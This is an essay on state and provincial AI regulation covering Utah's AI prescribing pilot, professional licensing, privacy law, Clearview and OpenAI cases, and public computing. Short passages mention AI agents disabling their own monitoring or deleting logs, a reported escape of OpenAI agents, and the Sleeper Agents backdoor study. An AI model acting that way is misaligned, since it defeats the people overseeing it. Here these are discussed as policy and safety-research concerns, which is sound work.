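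The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) commits the state not to enforce its ban on unlicensed practice as long as Doctronic keeps to the terms. It doesn't give the software a medical licence. The agreement lasts 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year, and either side can end it at any time.

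A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The software checks a national prescription database for a newer prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. If everything fits its guidelines, it recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new drug or change a dose, so it could not lawfully have doubled the blood thinner in the pharmacy example. It also may not renew controlled substances, but the original list of drugs it could renew included the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban.

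Human review decreases in stages. For the first 250 patients, doctors check every prescription renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, and for the next 1,000 they check every renewal after it is sent. From then on, they check 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises the results Utah released for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and referred the rest to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information on the others. They thought 31 percent of the referrals were overcautious. So in about 6.5 percent of all cases (9 percent of 72 percent), the AI would have renewed a prescription that the first doctor wasn't ready to renew. A second doctor looked at those cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside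 Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, and 97 percent of the recommended renewals were accepted by at least one doctor.

The figures are encouraging but weaker than they look. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a symptom it hadn't asked about. The 97 percent figure also counts a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approved it, and the renewals that the first doctor approved apparently didn't get the same second review. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other. The state has also begun an independent evaluation.

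Early in the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no disagreement riskier than "minor-to-moderate", but acknowledged that there was not yet robust evidence of benefits. Even with no serious errors in 250 patients, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as about 1.2 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The final stage's 5 to 10 percent sample would be poor at finding rare errors. If the AI made 10,000 renewals a month and one in 1,000 was dangerous, the sample would contain, on average, at most one of the 10 dangerous renewals.

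In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked for the trial's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement. The state refused because a doctor was still approving every renewal, and it reminded the members that their role was advisory (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The trial has since changed in ways that address some of the criticism. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether the AI should need access to a patient's existing health record (*Policy Memorandum*, 2026), and the state's slides mention improved record requirements and the removal of one drug from the list.

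Accountability is less settled. Utah agreed not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI authorised, so the board loses its usual power over them. Injured patients can still sue, but Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) noted that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system. The state says it has since had those terms clarified. Doctronic has malpractice insurance for its AI, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026).

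Utah also can't waive federal law. Bressman argues that the software meets the Food and Drug Administration's definition of a medical device, and the agency has not authorised any generative AI model as one. The trial therefore depends on the agency not intervening, and Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the agency has signalled it doesn't plan to.

Doctronic was still in the first stage after seven months, but Utah has moved on to harder tasks with other companies. In October it let Nolla Health's AI write initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of review by doctors (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that four such trials are now under way or approved, and the state's slides mention about 40 more proposals.

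### A licence for the AI itself

Some scholars would replace these one-off waivers with licences for AI systems. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) consider the idea because device rules suit software with one narrow task, but a language model can interpret test results, suggest doses and counsel patients. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* describes their plan, in which a new federal board would set common standards, federal regulators would assess systems before sale, and state medical boards could handle discipline.

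The analogy with doctors is imperfect. An exam works for people because someone who passes it usually also has the ordinary abilities it doesn't test. Bressman warns that a model can excel at exam questions and still invent facts or flatter patients. Discipline could be more effective for AI than for doctors, because suspending a system's licence would stop every copy at once.

### Free speech

Much professional work consists of speech, and the First Amendment limits how states can regulate it. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), licensed counsellor Kaley Chiles challenged a Colorado ban on "conversion therapy", which tries to change a young person's sexual orientation or gender identity. Colorado defended the ban as regulation of treatment, but the Court ruled 8–1 for Chiles in March. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) explains that the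 law must pass strict scrutiny, the hardest First Amendment test, because it restricted talk therapy according to the counsellor's viewpoint.

Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* argues that the ruling dramatically shrinks the authority of professions to set norms for advice. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, took a milder view in her concurrence. According to ReligiousLiberty.TV's (2026) summary, the concurrence holds that states can still regulate professional speech through viewpoint-neutral rules.

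Illinois's therapy ban looks fairly safe under Kagan's reasoning because it applies whatever the chatbot recommends. Licence requirements are also easier to defend than rules about what to say. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Says History Backs NJ Telehealth License Rule*, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey did not apply strict scrutiny when it upheld the state's licence requirement for out-of-state doctors who treat patients by video. Falsely claiming to hold a licence, as Emilie allegedly did, is ordinary deception. Laws that reserve certain words for certain professionals are more doubtful when no one is deceived. CIR, a legal group, is challenging a Louisiana law that stops licensed counsellors from describing their work as "psychological".

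A rule aimed directly at harmful advice would be the most open to a free-speech challenge. If a state barred chatbots from encouraging patients to stop taking prescribed medicine but let them encourage patients to keep taking it, a company could argue that the state was favoring one viewpoint. The state would have a strong interest in preventing deaths, and courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. Still, Chiles gives companies a new argument against the rules that would do the most to reduce sycophancy.

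### Boards that protect their members

Board members have a financial interest in keeping competitors out. In the 2000s, dentists on North Carolina's dental board sent at least 47 letters ordering non-dentists, who charged less, to stop whitening teeth. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that a board controlled by active members of the profession isn't immune from federal antitrust law unless the state actively supervises it.

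A medical board could use AI's real faults as an excuse to ban it even where it did better than doctors. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill, would put clinical AI under a separate board of technologists and clinicians and declare that rules must not protect human incumbents. But the technologists might have interests of their own, and an office created to try out AI might be slow to admit that a trial had failed. Utah's doctors had good medical reasons for objecting. Publishing the error rates of both doctors and AI would help outsiders judge which side was right.

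### Licensing AI engineers

None of these licences covers the people who build the models. The law professor Chinmayi Sharma proposed in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2024) that engineers should need a licence to build commercial AI products, and that the profession should develop and enforce its own standards. A narrower version would license only a safety officer, whose approval a developer would need for its most dangerous decisions.

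The main advantage of licensing is that a licensed engineer would already be inside the laboratory, where a state has no inspectors. She would owe a duty to the public as well as to her employer. If she refused to approve an unsafe step, the company couldn't give the job to somebody without a licence. States have disciplined engineers through their licences for decades. After two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel in 1981 and killed 114 people, Missouri took away the licences of the engineers responsible for the design.

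Most states exempt engineers who work on their employer's products from licensing, but they can narrow that exemption. Massachusetts did so in 2018, after overpressured gas lines set off fires and explosions north of Boston. It now requires a professional engineer's approval for gas utility work that could endanger the public. California could similarly require a professional engineer's approval before a company gives an AI model control over its own training or monitoring.

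But a licensing board needs a standard to enforce. Engineers broadly agree on how to calculate whether a beam will hold, and the Kansas City engineers had failed to do that calculation. Nobody has an equivalent calculation for whether a model will deceive its developer. The Association for Computing Machinery opposed licensing software engineers in 1999 because it thought the field too immature, and the American licensing exam for them ended in 2019 after attracting 81 candidates in six years. Alberta's engineering regulator tried to stop a technology company from calling its staff "software engineers" but lost in court in 2023, and the province then exempted the title.

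A licence could also mislead the public into thinking that someone had shown the model was safe. The leading companies would supply most of the experts for the board, and could shape its rules to burden smaller rivals. Hundreds of people contribute to a model, as do earlier models, so it would often be unclear whose mistake caused a failure. Developers could move the work to another state. The White House's proposal to stop states from regulating AI development would probably preempt such a licence if Congress adopted it.

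Licensing a single officer avoids some of these problems. States already require each pharmacy to name a pharmacist in charge, who answers to the board for how the pharmacy operates. A state could similarly require an AI safety officer to read the results of specified tests before an internal model receives new permissions, and to keep a signed record of the decision. A board could then discipline her for signing without reading the results or for hiding a model's escape, even if it couldn't judge whether the model was safe. The company would still pay her salary, so she would need legal protection against dismissal before the state could expect her to refuse permissions.

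## Privacy law and how state rules spread

The United States has no general federal privacy law for companies, so the states have been writing their own for almost two decades. Many of the companies these laws cover, such as Google and Meta, now build AI models. Privacy law is therefore the best test so far of whether a state can change how a national technology company behaves. Illinois has relied mainly on lawsuits by individuals, California on a specialised regulator, and Texas on very large suits by its attorney general.

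### Lawsuits by individuals in Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the face, hand or eye. Before collecting any of these, a company must tell people in writing what it is collecting and why, and get their written consent. If it doesn't, each person affected can sue for $1,000 for a careless violation, or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one.

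In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court let a mother sue the Six Flags amusement parks under the state's biometric privacy law for taking her 14-year-old son's thumbprint without consent, although she didn't claim that anyone had misused it. Someone injured by an AI system usually has to prove physical or financial harm, but under the Illinois law it is enough to show that the company didn't get the required consent.

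Facebook used to scan users' photos and suggest the names of the people in them. It settled an Illinois class action over this practice for $650 million, and a judge approved the settlement in 2021. That November, Facebook said it would shut the system down worldwide and delete more than a billion face templates, citing public concern and unclear rules. Federal and European regulators had also put pressure on it, so the Illinois suit was probably only one cause of the shutdown.

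The penalties could also become disproportionate. In 2023 the same court held that a company breaks the law every time it scans someone without consent. White Castle, a hamburger chain whose employees used fingerprints to log in to work computers, estimated that it could owe 9,500 workers more than $17 billion. It settled for $9.4 million, and in 2024 the legislature limited each person to one award for repeated scans.

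Some companies withhold products or features from Illinois. Sony would not sell its robot dog Aibo there because the dog recognises faces, and Google turned off face recognition on its Nest home cameras in the state. This protects only people in Illinois.

### California's regulator and Texas's attorney general

California's Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 lets residents find out what data a company has about them and require the company to delete it or stop selling it. Voters strengthened the law in 2020 and created an agency to enforce it. Individuals can sue only over some data breaches.

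The early fines from California's privacy agency were far smaller than the Illinois settlements, but the agency can write detailed rules and keep working on a problem after a case ends. Unlike a court judgment against one data broker, the website it opened in January 2026 lets a Californian use a single request to ask all registered data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, to delete her records.

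Texas's biometric law allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, but only the attorney general can sue. The state has used this law and its consumer-protection law to win the largest privacy settlements any single state has obtained.

| State | Company | Payment | Change in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Facebook | $650 million, 2021 | Ended face tagging worldwide, partly for other reasons |
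| Illinois | Google | $100 million, 2022 | Google Photos still groups pictures by face |
| California | Honda | $632,500, 2025 | Easier ways to opt out of data sales |
| California | Tractor Supply | $1.35 million, 2025 | Must honour opt-out signals sent by browsers |
| Texas | Meta | $1.4 billion, 2024 | Must tell the state about activities that its biometric law may cover |
| Texas | Google | $1.375 billion, 2025 | No new product changes, according to Google |

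The size of a payment is a poor guide to how much a company changed. Meta announced that Facebook would end face tagging three months before Texas sued, and Google said it had long since changed the policies at issue. Meta's total payment, spread over five years, was about 1 percent of its 2023 revenue.

A Texas case that ended without a fine did more to address unreliable AI. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals software that summarised patients' records, and advertised fewer than one severe invented statement (a "hallucination") per 100,000. The attorney general concluded the figure was probably inaccurate. In a 2024 settlement, the company agreed to be accurate about how well its products work and to tell hospitals about their known risks. Doctors have more reason to check a summary if they know how often the summaries are wrong.

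### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, copies photographs of faces from public websites and turns each face into a numerical code. Its customers, mostly police forces, upload a picture of someone and get matching photos with links to where they appeared. By 2023, Clearview had collected about 30 billion images without asking the people in them.

In Illinois, the American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview in 2020 and settled in 2022. Clearview agreed not to give most private companies access to its database anywhere in the country, and not to sell to anyone in Illinois, including the police, for five years. In a separate class action, Clearview had too little cash to pay damages. A federal judge approved a settlement in 2025 that gave the class a 23 percent stake in the company, worth about $52 million, so class members gain if the company grows.

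The Canadian cases began in 2020 with a joint investigation by the federal, British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec privacy commissioners. Clearview left the Canadian market during the investigation. In December 2021 the three provincial commissioners ordered the company to stop collecting facial images of people in their provinces and to delete the ones it had. Clearview asked courts in all three provinces to overturn the orders, arguing among other things that a province had no power over a company that did no business there.

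Clearview lost in British Columbia's Supreme Court in 2024 and again in the province's Court of Appeal in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026). Both sides accepted that the province needed a "real and substantial connection" to the company. The court easily found one for the period when Clearview was marketing to local customers, and held that a regulator can still act on what a company did before it left.

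The harder question was whether Clearview still had such a connection after it left in July 2020. It had no local customers, and nobody had shown that its servers were in the province. Clearview argued that it collected images without regard to location, so any British Columbian faces were incidental. But the court concluded that a business that depends on gathering faces from everywhere, and claims it can't exclude British Columbia, depends on British Columbia too. Otherwise, any company that collected personal data with a global web crawler would be immune from provincial privacy law.

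Clearview warned that if provincial law applied to it, one photograph of one resident could bring a foreign company under that law. The court answered that Clearview's collection was systematic and enormous in scale, which leaves open whether the law covers companies that collect less. Blakes' *Connections Matter* (2026) notes a further limit. In a case against Airbnb, the same court held that a foreign company's relationship to other defendants isn't a sufficient connection to the province by itself.

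Alberta's Court of King's Bench had reached a similar result in 2025. According to Mondaq, it held that whom the data described mattered, not where the servers were. But Clearview also won in part. Alberta let companies use "publicly available" information without consent, and a regulation defined the term with the examples of magazines, books and newspapers. Canadian Lawyer's *Clearview AI Inc v Alberta (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* explains that the judge struck out those examples because they excluded nearly everything on the internet, which unjustifiably limited the freedom of expression of search engines and others. The order survived because a reasonable person would still not consider mass face scanning an appropriate purpose.

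The Clearview cases aren't over. In April 2026, Clearview asked the Supreme Court of Canada for permission to appeal the British Columbia ruling. The court's docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026) showed no decision by early June. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Judicial Reviews* (2021) listed an Alberta appeal for 9 October. In Quebec, the law firm DWW found a 2025 ruling on what to keep confidential but none on the order itself.

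Once a company has made a change for one state, it has trouble convincing another government that the change is impossible. Illinois influenced these cases in this way, though no Canadian legislature copied its law. During the Illinois litigation, Clearview had agreed to stop acquiring images of residents' faces and to block searches of those it held. It told British Columbia's commissioner that it could not do the same there, but didn't explain why. The appeal court counted the lack of explanation in favour of the order, and the Alberta judge told Clearview to report within 50 days on steps like those it had agreed to in Illinois.

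American courts have also let states reach companies based elsewhere. In 2025 the federal appeals court for the western states allowed a Californian to sue the Canadian company Shopify in California for taking data from his phone. But a distant company may not comply with a ruling against it. France fined Clearview €20 million in 2022 and added €5.2 million the next year because the company had not shown that it had complied.

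### What Canada found about ChatGPT

AI developers also collect much of their training data from the public web. The same four commissioners spent about three years investigating how OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and published their findings in May 2026. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) reports that scraping supplied more than 99 percent of the data for the first stage of training. The sources included discussion forums and social media, where people mention their illnesses and political views and spread rumours about each other. All four concluded that OpenAI had broken their jurisdictions' privacy laws.

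During the Canadian investigation, OpenAI built a filter that masks names, phone numbers and other personal details before training. It retired both models, introduced tests of factual accuracy for GPT-5, and agreed to warn people who use ChatGPT without an account that it may train on their conversations. European regulators had also been pressing OpenAI, so these changes were not due to the Canadian investigation alone.

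The federal commissioner accepted these steps and treated the complaint as conditionally resolved. The commissioners of British Columbia and Alberta did not, because OpenAI had no consent from the people whose data it scraped and no way to get it. Quebec's commissioner also left consent unresolved. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* attributes the split to differences between statutes that Canadian law treats as "substantially similar".

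Scassa notes in *New Clearview AI Decision has Implications for OpenAI Investigation* that the three provincial commissioners can issue binding orders and the federal one can't. British Columbia and Alberta found that OpenAI could not meet their consent rules, but they joined in recommendations and monitoring instead of ordering it to withdraw ChatGPT. Developers could reasonably conclude that a province is unlikely to ban a product that a large share of its residents use.

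### The California effect

The political scientist David Vogel coined the term "California effect" for the way a strict state's rules can spread beyond its borders. His main example, in *Trading Up* (1995), was car exhaust. California set tighter limits than the federal government, carmakers built cleaner cars to sell there, and other states then adopted the California limits. A company may choose to apply such a rule everywhere, and once it has paid to comply, it has a reason to want its competitors bound by the same rule.

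The effect depends on three conditions. The state's market must be too valuable to give up, and making a separate version for it must cost more than applying the rule everywhere. The rule must also cover whatever residents buy, wherever it is made, because a company can avoid a rule that applies only to factories in the state by moving the factory.

California's privacy law meets the first condition because the state has 39 million people, and the third because the law protects residents wherever the company is. Microsoft announced in 2019 that it would extend the law's main rights to customers throughout the United States. From 2027, California will also require browsers to include a setting that tells websites not to sell the user's data. Browser makers will probably offer the setting to everyone, since maintaining a separate browser for California would be extra work.

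The second condition often fails for software, because a company can check where a user is and switch a feature on or off. In 2018 the photo app Ever began asking users in Illinois, Texas, Washington and the European Union before it scanned their faces, but left scanning on by default for everyone else. In 2023 Meta blocked news for all Canadians rather than pay publishers under a new federal law, although Canada has about as many people as California.

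The conditions apply very differently to the three stages of an AI model's life.

| Condition | Training | Deployment | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuable market | Yes, if the developer wants to sell the model there | Yes in California, doubtful in a small state | No sale to lose |
| Costly to vary | Yes, one model serves everyone | Usually not | Usually not, if the work can move |
| Follows the resident | Yes, for rules about residents' data | Yes | Rarely, as no resident need be involved |

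A state rule is most likely to spread when it applies to training. A developer can't cheaply train one model for Alberta and another for the rest of the world, so OpenAI applied its new filter to its models in general. Leaving Alberta would not necessarily remove Albertans' information from the training data. But a developer may be able to change a model's behaviour in one state by adding an instruction for users there, without changing the underlying model.

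States can also exempt AI training from privacy rules. Since January 2026, Texas has excluded most AI training from its biometric law, unless someone uses the resulting system to identify particular people.

Internal use meets none of the conditions well. If California required human approval before an AI agent could edit its own training code, a company could move that work to Nevada. California could try to prevent this by banning the sale of any model developed without such approval. The Supreme Court upheld the state's pork law, which worked the same way. But a sales ban would work only for models that the company eventually wanted to sell, and the federal proposals to preempt rules on AI development could override it.

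### Weaker copies

Nineteen states had general consumer-privacy acts by the end of 2025, or twenty counting Florida's narrower one. Most modeled theirs on Virginia's 2021 act rather than California's. Reuters reported that an Amazon lobbyist had given the Virginia bill's sponsor the original draft. Virginia's act leaves enforcement to the attorney general, excludes employees' data and gives companies 30 days to fix a violation before they face a penalty.

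Some later acts were weaker still. Utah and Iowa gave people no right to refuse automated profiling and did not require companies to assess risks. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which campaigns for strict privacy laws, gave nearly half of the nineteen acts a failing grade in 2025 and none of them an A. A few states passed stricter rules. Maryland banned the sale of sensitive data in 2024, and Minnesota gave people the right to question an important decision based on profiling and learn the reason for it.

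The private right to sue, which produced the Illinois settlements, has spread least. Texas and Washington passed biometric laws after Illinois did but left enforcement to their attorneys general. Legislators in other states and the companies' lobbyists could see how much the Illinois law cost companies. By contrast, the frontier-AI laws of New York and Illinois closely follow California's SB 53, which doesn't let the public sue over violations.

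Congress has not replaced the state acts because Republicans have generally wanted a federal law that overrides the states and doesn't let individuals sue, while many Democrats have wanted the reverse. A compromise bill passed a House committee 53–2 in 2022, but Californians, including Speaker Nancy Pelosi, objected that it would weaken their state's protections, and it never reached a full House vote. Another compromise failed in 2024. The weaker state acts may also have made a federal law less urgent for business, because a company can comply with most of them through one set of procedures.

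### Decisions made by software

Some privacy laws now regulate automated decisions. Suppose a letting agency's software rejects a woman's application for a flat because it has confused her with an evicted tenant.

Quebec's Law 25, a 2021 privacy reform, requires an organization to tell a person when software alone has made a decision about them. If the person asks, the organization must say which personal information the software used and the main factors behind the decision. The person can correct that information and put their case to an employee able to review the decision. The largest fines are C$25 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is more.

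Law 25 also requires companies to notify Quebec's commissioner at least 60 days before they start using a biometric database. The grocery chain Metro wanted to use face recognition against shoplifters. The commissioner examined the system before the stores used it on customers, and decided in April 2026 that the trial could go ahead, according to National Law Review's *The CAI’s Facial Recognition Ruling* (2026).

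California's rules on automated decisions begin to apply in January 2027 and cover housing, jobs, lending, education and health care. A company must notify people before it uses software to make these decisions about them, explain on request how the software reached a result, and let them either opt out or, in many cases, appeal to a human. Colorado's replacement AI law will also cover software that only helps someone make a decision.

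In both California and Quebec, the rules on automated decisions do not apply if a person really makes the decision. A company could be tempted to have an employee approve the system's outputs without reviewing them. To prevent this, California's regulations count human involvement only if the employee knows how to interpret the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. An employee with forty seconds per case would probably not qualify, but the company makes that judgment first, and an applicant cannot easily find out how long anyone spent on her file.

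California also requires companies to assess the privacy risks of some activities, including training software to make these decisions or to recognise faces. A 2024 draft would have required an assessment before a company used personal data to train a large language model. Business groups objected, Governor Newsom urged the agency to narrow its rules, and the final version left language models out.

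### Deleting a model

Deletion orders can cost a company far more than a fine. An organisation that breaks British Columbia's privacy act faces a fine of at most C$100,000, a negligible sum for a large AI company. Clearview is fighting a similar order in Britain and argues that having to delete the data could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026).

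Deleting data does not necessarily remove what a model learned from it. Facebook deleted its users' face templates in 2021 but kept the recognition software. That same year, the Federal Trade Commission made the company behind the photo app Ever delete the face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures. State attorneys general could ask courts for the same remedy in consumer-protection cases.

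The choice is more extreme with a language model. OpenAI told the Canadian commissioners that it can't currently remove one person's information from a trained model, and can only block it from ChatGPT's answers and leave it out of future training. A regulator who wanted more would have to order the whole model deleted, which would punish millions of users along with the developer. OpenAI had already retired both models the commissioners investigated by the time they published their findings. Later models can also be trained on an earlier model's output, so deleting the earlier model may not remove everything it learned.

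### Privacy law and loss of control

These laws work fairly well when software makes an unfair or unexplained decision about someone. The woman who lost the flat knows something went wrong, the company holds data about her, and an explanation may reveal the mistake. An AI agent disabling its own monitoring inside a laboratory may involve no decision about any person. A privacy regulator could order a company to delete a dangerous model if it was trained on unlawful data, but not if the data were properly licensed.

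The Canadian investigation touched on a wider safety problem, the haste that comes from competition. One of OpenAI's founders had said that other language models were already available when it launched ChatGPT, so the company thought it would be "good to go" if its own was more factual and safer than those. The commissioners quoted this remark as evidence that OpenAI had not taken proper responsibility for personal information. They said other foreseeable harms to individuals and society were outside their mandate.

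Data security rules are more useful against loss of control. California will require large companies that handle many people's data to have yearly cybersecurity audits, with the first reports due in 2028. The auditor must check things like who can use which accounts and whether the company keeps logs. If an AI agent works on a system that holds personal data, the auditor might notice that the agent has permission to delete the logs.

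Every state also requires companies to notify people when somebody steals certain kinds of personal data, and many require notice to the attorney general. If an escaped agent copied another company's customer records, that company would have to report the theft. But it might not know that an AI was responsible, and the developer would generally not have to report the theft unless the data were its own.

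## Public computing and control over data-centre sites

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, a building to hold them, and as much electricity as a town uses. A state can buy chips and decide who may use them. It can also decide whether a private company gets the land, permits and electricity for its data centre. Both powers are sometimes called control over "compute", but a state needs the first to supply researchers and the second to restrict private companies. New York uses both. In July 2026 its governor paused state permits for large data centres but exempted the supercomputer that the state is helping to pay for.

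### Empire AI

That supercomputer belongs to Empire AI, a consortium of New York universities and research institutes. Empire AI lists the state and city university systems, Columbia, Cornell and New York University among its founding members. It has a budget of more than $500 million, including up to $340 million from the state, according to CNYBJ, a regional business journal.

The consortium is building in three phases at the University at Buffalo. The first machine, Alpha, began running in 2024 with money from the Simons Foundation, a private charity. Columbia University's *Empire AI* says it has 13 servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips. The second, Beta, cost $40 million and came fully online in August 2026. UBNow's *Empire AI Beta, housed at UB, now fully online* (2026) says Beta has 11 times Alpha's training capacity and reports that more than 300 projects are waiting to use it.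 Buffalo expects to finish the permanent facility, Gamma, by the end of 2027, but Columbia doesn't expect the full system to run until the first half of 2028.

The projects cover fields such as health care, climate science and cybersecurity. Columbia warns its researchers that Empire AI isn't certified to hold sensitive data, so they can't use it to study, for example, real chatbot conversations in which people describe their illnesses.

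### CalCompute

California has planned a public cloud called CalCompute but has not built it. SB 53, the state's frontier-AI law, provides for a consortium inside the Government Operations Agency to design it. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, calls for AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" and directs the consortium to try to place CalCompute within the University of California.

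The consortium is to have 14 members from universities, unions, public-interest groups and technical fields. It can't form until the legislature funds it, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project. The consortium's only task is to write a report by 1 January 2027. It then dissolves, leaving the legislature to decide whether to build anything. In August 2026, the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, showed the deadline but no report.

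### Comparison with a frontier cluster

In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI opened a cluster called Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, with 100,000 H100 chips. The largest clusters have since become several times larger, so Colossus in its first year is a low benchmark.

Suppose each system had to train a model using 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the threshold above which California's law treats a model as frontier. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but in practice a training run achieves perhaps 40 percent of that.

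| System | Size in H100 chips | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Empire AI Alpha | 104 | 76 years |
| Empire AI Beta | about 1,144 | 7 years |
| Colossus, 2024 | 100,000 | 29 days |

Beta's size in the table is Alpha's multiplied by 11, which probably overstates it. OwnYourAI, a software vendor, reports that Beta has 288 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. If so, the official figure works out to four H100s per B200, and the gain would be smaller for many training jobs. If 300 projects shared Beta equally, each would get the equivalent of about four H100s.

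Money won't close this gap soon. Even if New York spent all $500 million on machines at Beta's price, and none on buildings or staff, it would have the equivalent of about 14,000 H100s, a seventh of what xAI had in 2024.

### Safety research on public machines

Running a model takes far less computing than training one. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) needs about a terabyte of memory if each parameter takes up one byte. Two of Alpha's servers could hold it. New York's researchers can therefore study very large models if their developers have published the parameters.

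This matters most for interpretability, the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour, because researchers have to look inside the model. They can also build faulty models on purpose. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security holes when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour. A university could repeat such an experiment on an open model without a developer's permission, and test whether a new method finds the hidden behaviour.

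Public chips help much less with independent evaluation of a closed model such as ChatGPT. The evaluator sends questions to a model running on the developer's machines, so she needs an account, a budget and perhaps legal protection. To examine a version that the company uses only internally, she would need the company's consent or a law that compels access, however much public computing the state builds.

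A state that owns computers can decide what they are used for. If New York reserved a fifth of Beta for safety research, the researchers would have the equivalent of about 229 H100s running all the time, more than twice all of Alpha. The state could also require users to publish failed experiments as well as successful ones, and to keep AI agents under test off the internet. The second condition is reasonable after the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. California's report is supposed to recommend how CalCompute would choose users and projects, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition's *Coalition Research*. Lawmakers could write a reserved share for safety research into the statute that follows.

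One objection to public computing is that it also makes AI more powerful, which may add to the danger. Academics can make AI more capable without a frontier cluster. FlashAttention, a 2022 method from researchers at Stanford and the University at Buffalo, made training faster by rearranging one of the main calculations in language models so that chips spent less time moving data. AI companies adopted it widely. Safety research can also contribute, since someone who understands why a model fails may also learn how to make it more capable.

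Supporters can reply that companies already spend so much on capability that a machine a hundredth the size of their clusters adds little, whereas outside safety researchers start with almost nothing. This is a good argument for reserving hours for safety research. It is a weaker argument for general access, because an idea developed with little computing power can spread widely, as FlashAttention did. A state worried about this could screen out projects that mainly aim to make training more efficient, though it would also turn away some useful science.

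### Zoning and environmental permits

In most states, a city, county or township decides through zoning where private data centres can be built. In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, Michigan, voted four to one against rezoning 575 acres of farmland for a data centre. The developer immediately sued, accusing the township of illegally excluding a lawful kind of building. The AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026) describes the settlement, under which the project went ahead on 250 acres and the community received $14 million. The site became part of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme.

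Local conditions on data centres usually concern noise, appearance and water supply. Divide County, North Dakota, limits continuous noise from data centres to 50 decibels by day and 45 at night. Phoenix requires very large water users to meet 30 percent of their demand with recycled or conserved water. Enforcement can be weak. In Prince William County, Virginia, the fine for repeated noise violations is capped at $5,000.

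States can also control data-centre sites through environmental review. New York's Executive Order 62 stops the state's environmental department from processing certain permits for data centres that use 50 megawatts or more, roughly what 40,000 American homes use. The pause lasts until another agency finishes a statewide study of energy, water, air quality, noise and effects on disadvantaged communities. According to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), the order exempts applications that were already complete and doesn't affect local permits. The headline of Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the affected projects at $10 billion, twenty times Empire AI's budget.

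The 50-megawatt threshold makes sense for a power grid but not for AI safety. A cluster uses about 1.5 kilowatts per H100, including cooling, so a site just under 50 megawatts could run about 33,000 H100s and finish the training run in the table in three months. In June, the legislature passed a stricter bill that covers data centres from one megawatt up. The bill had not yet reached the governor at the start of December, as Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough*.

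### Electricity

State utility commissions approve electricity companies' prices and the terms on which they connect customers. Several have written special tariffs for "large loads", mainly so that households don't pay for power lines to a data centre that never opens. In 2025 Ohio's commission made new data centres in one utility's territory pay for at least 85 percent of the power they had reserved, whether they used it or not. Requests to that utility then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Many of the dropped requests were probably speculative, made by developers who asked for power in several places but planned to build in one.

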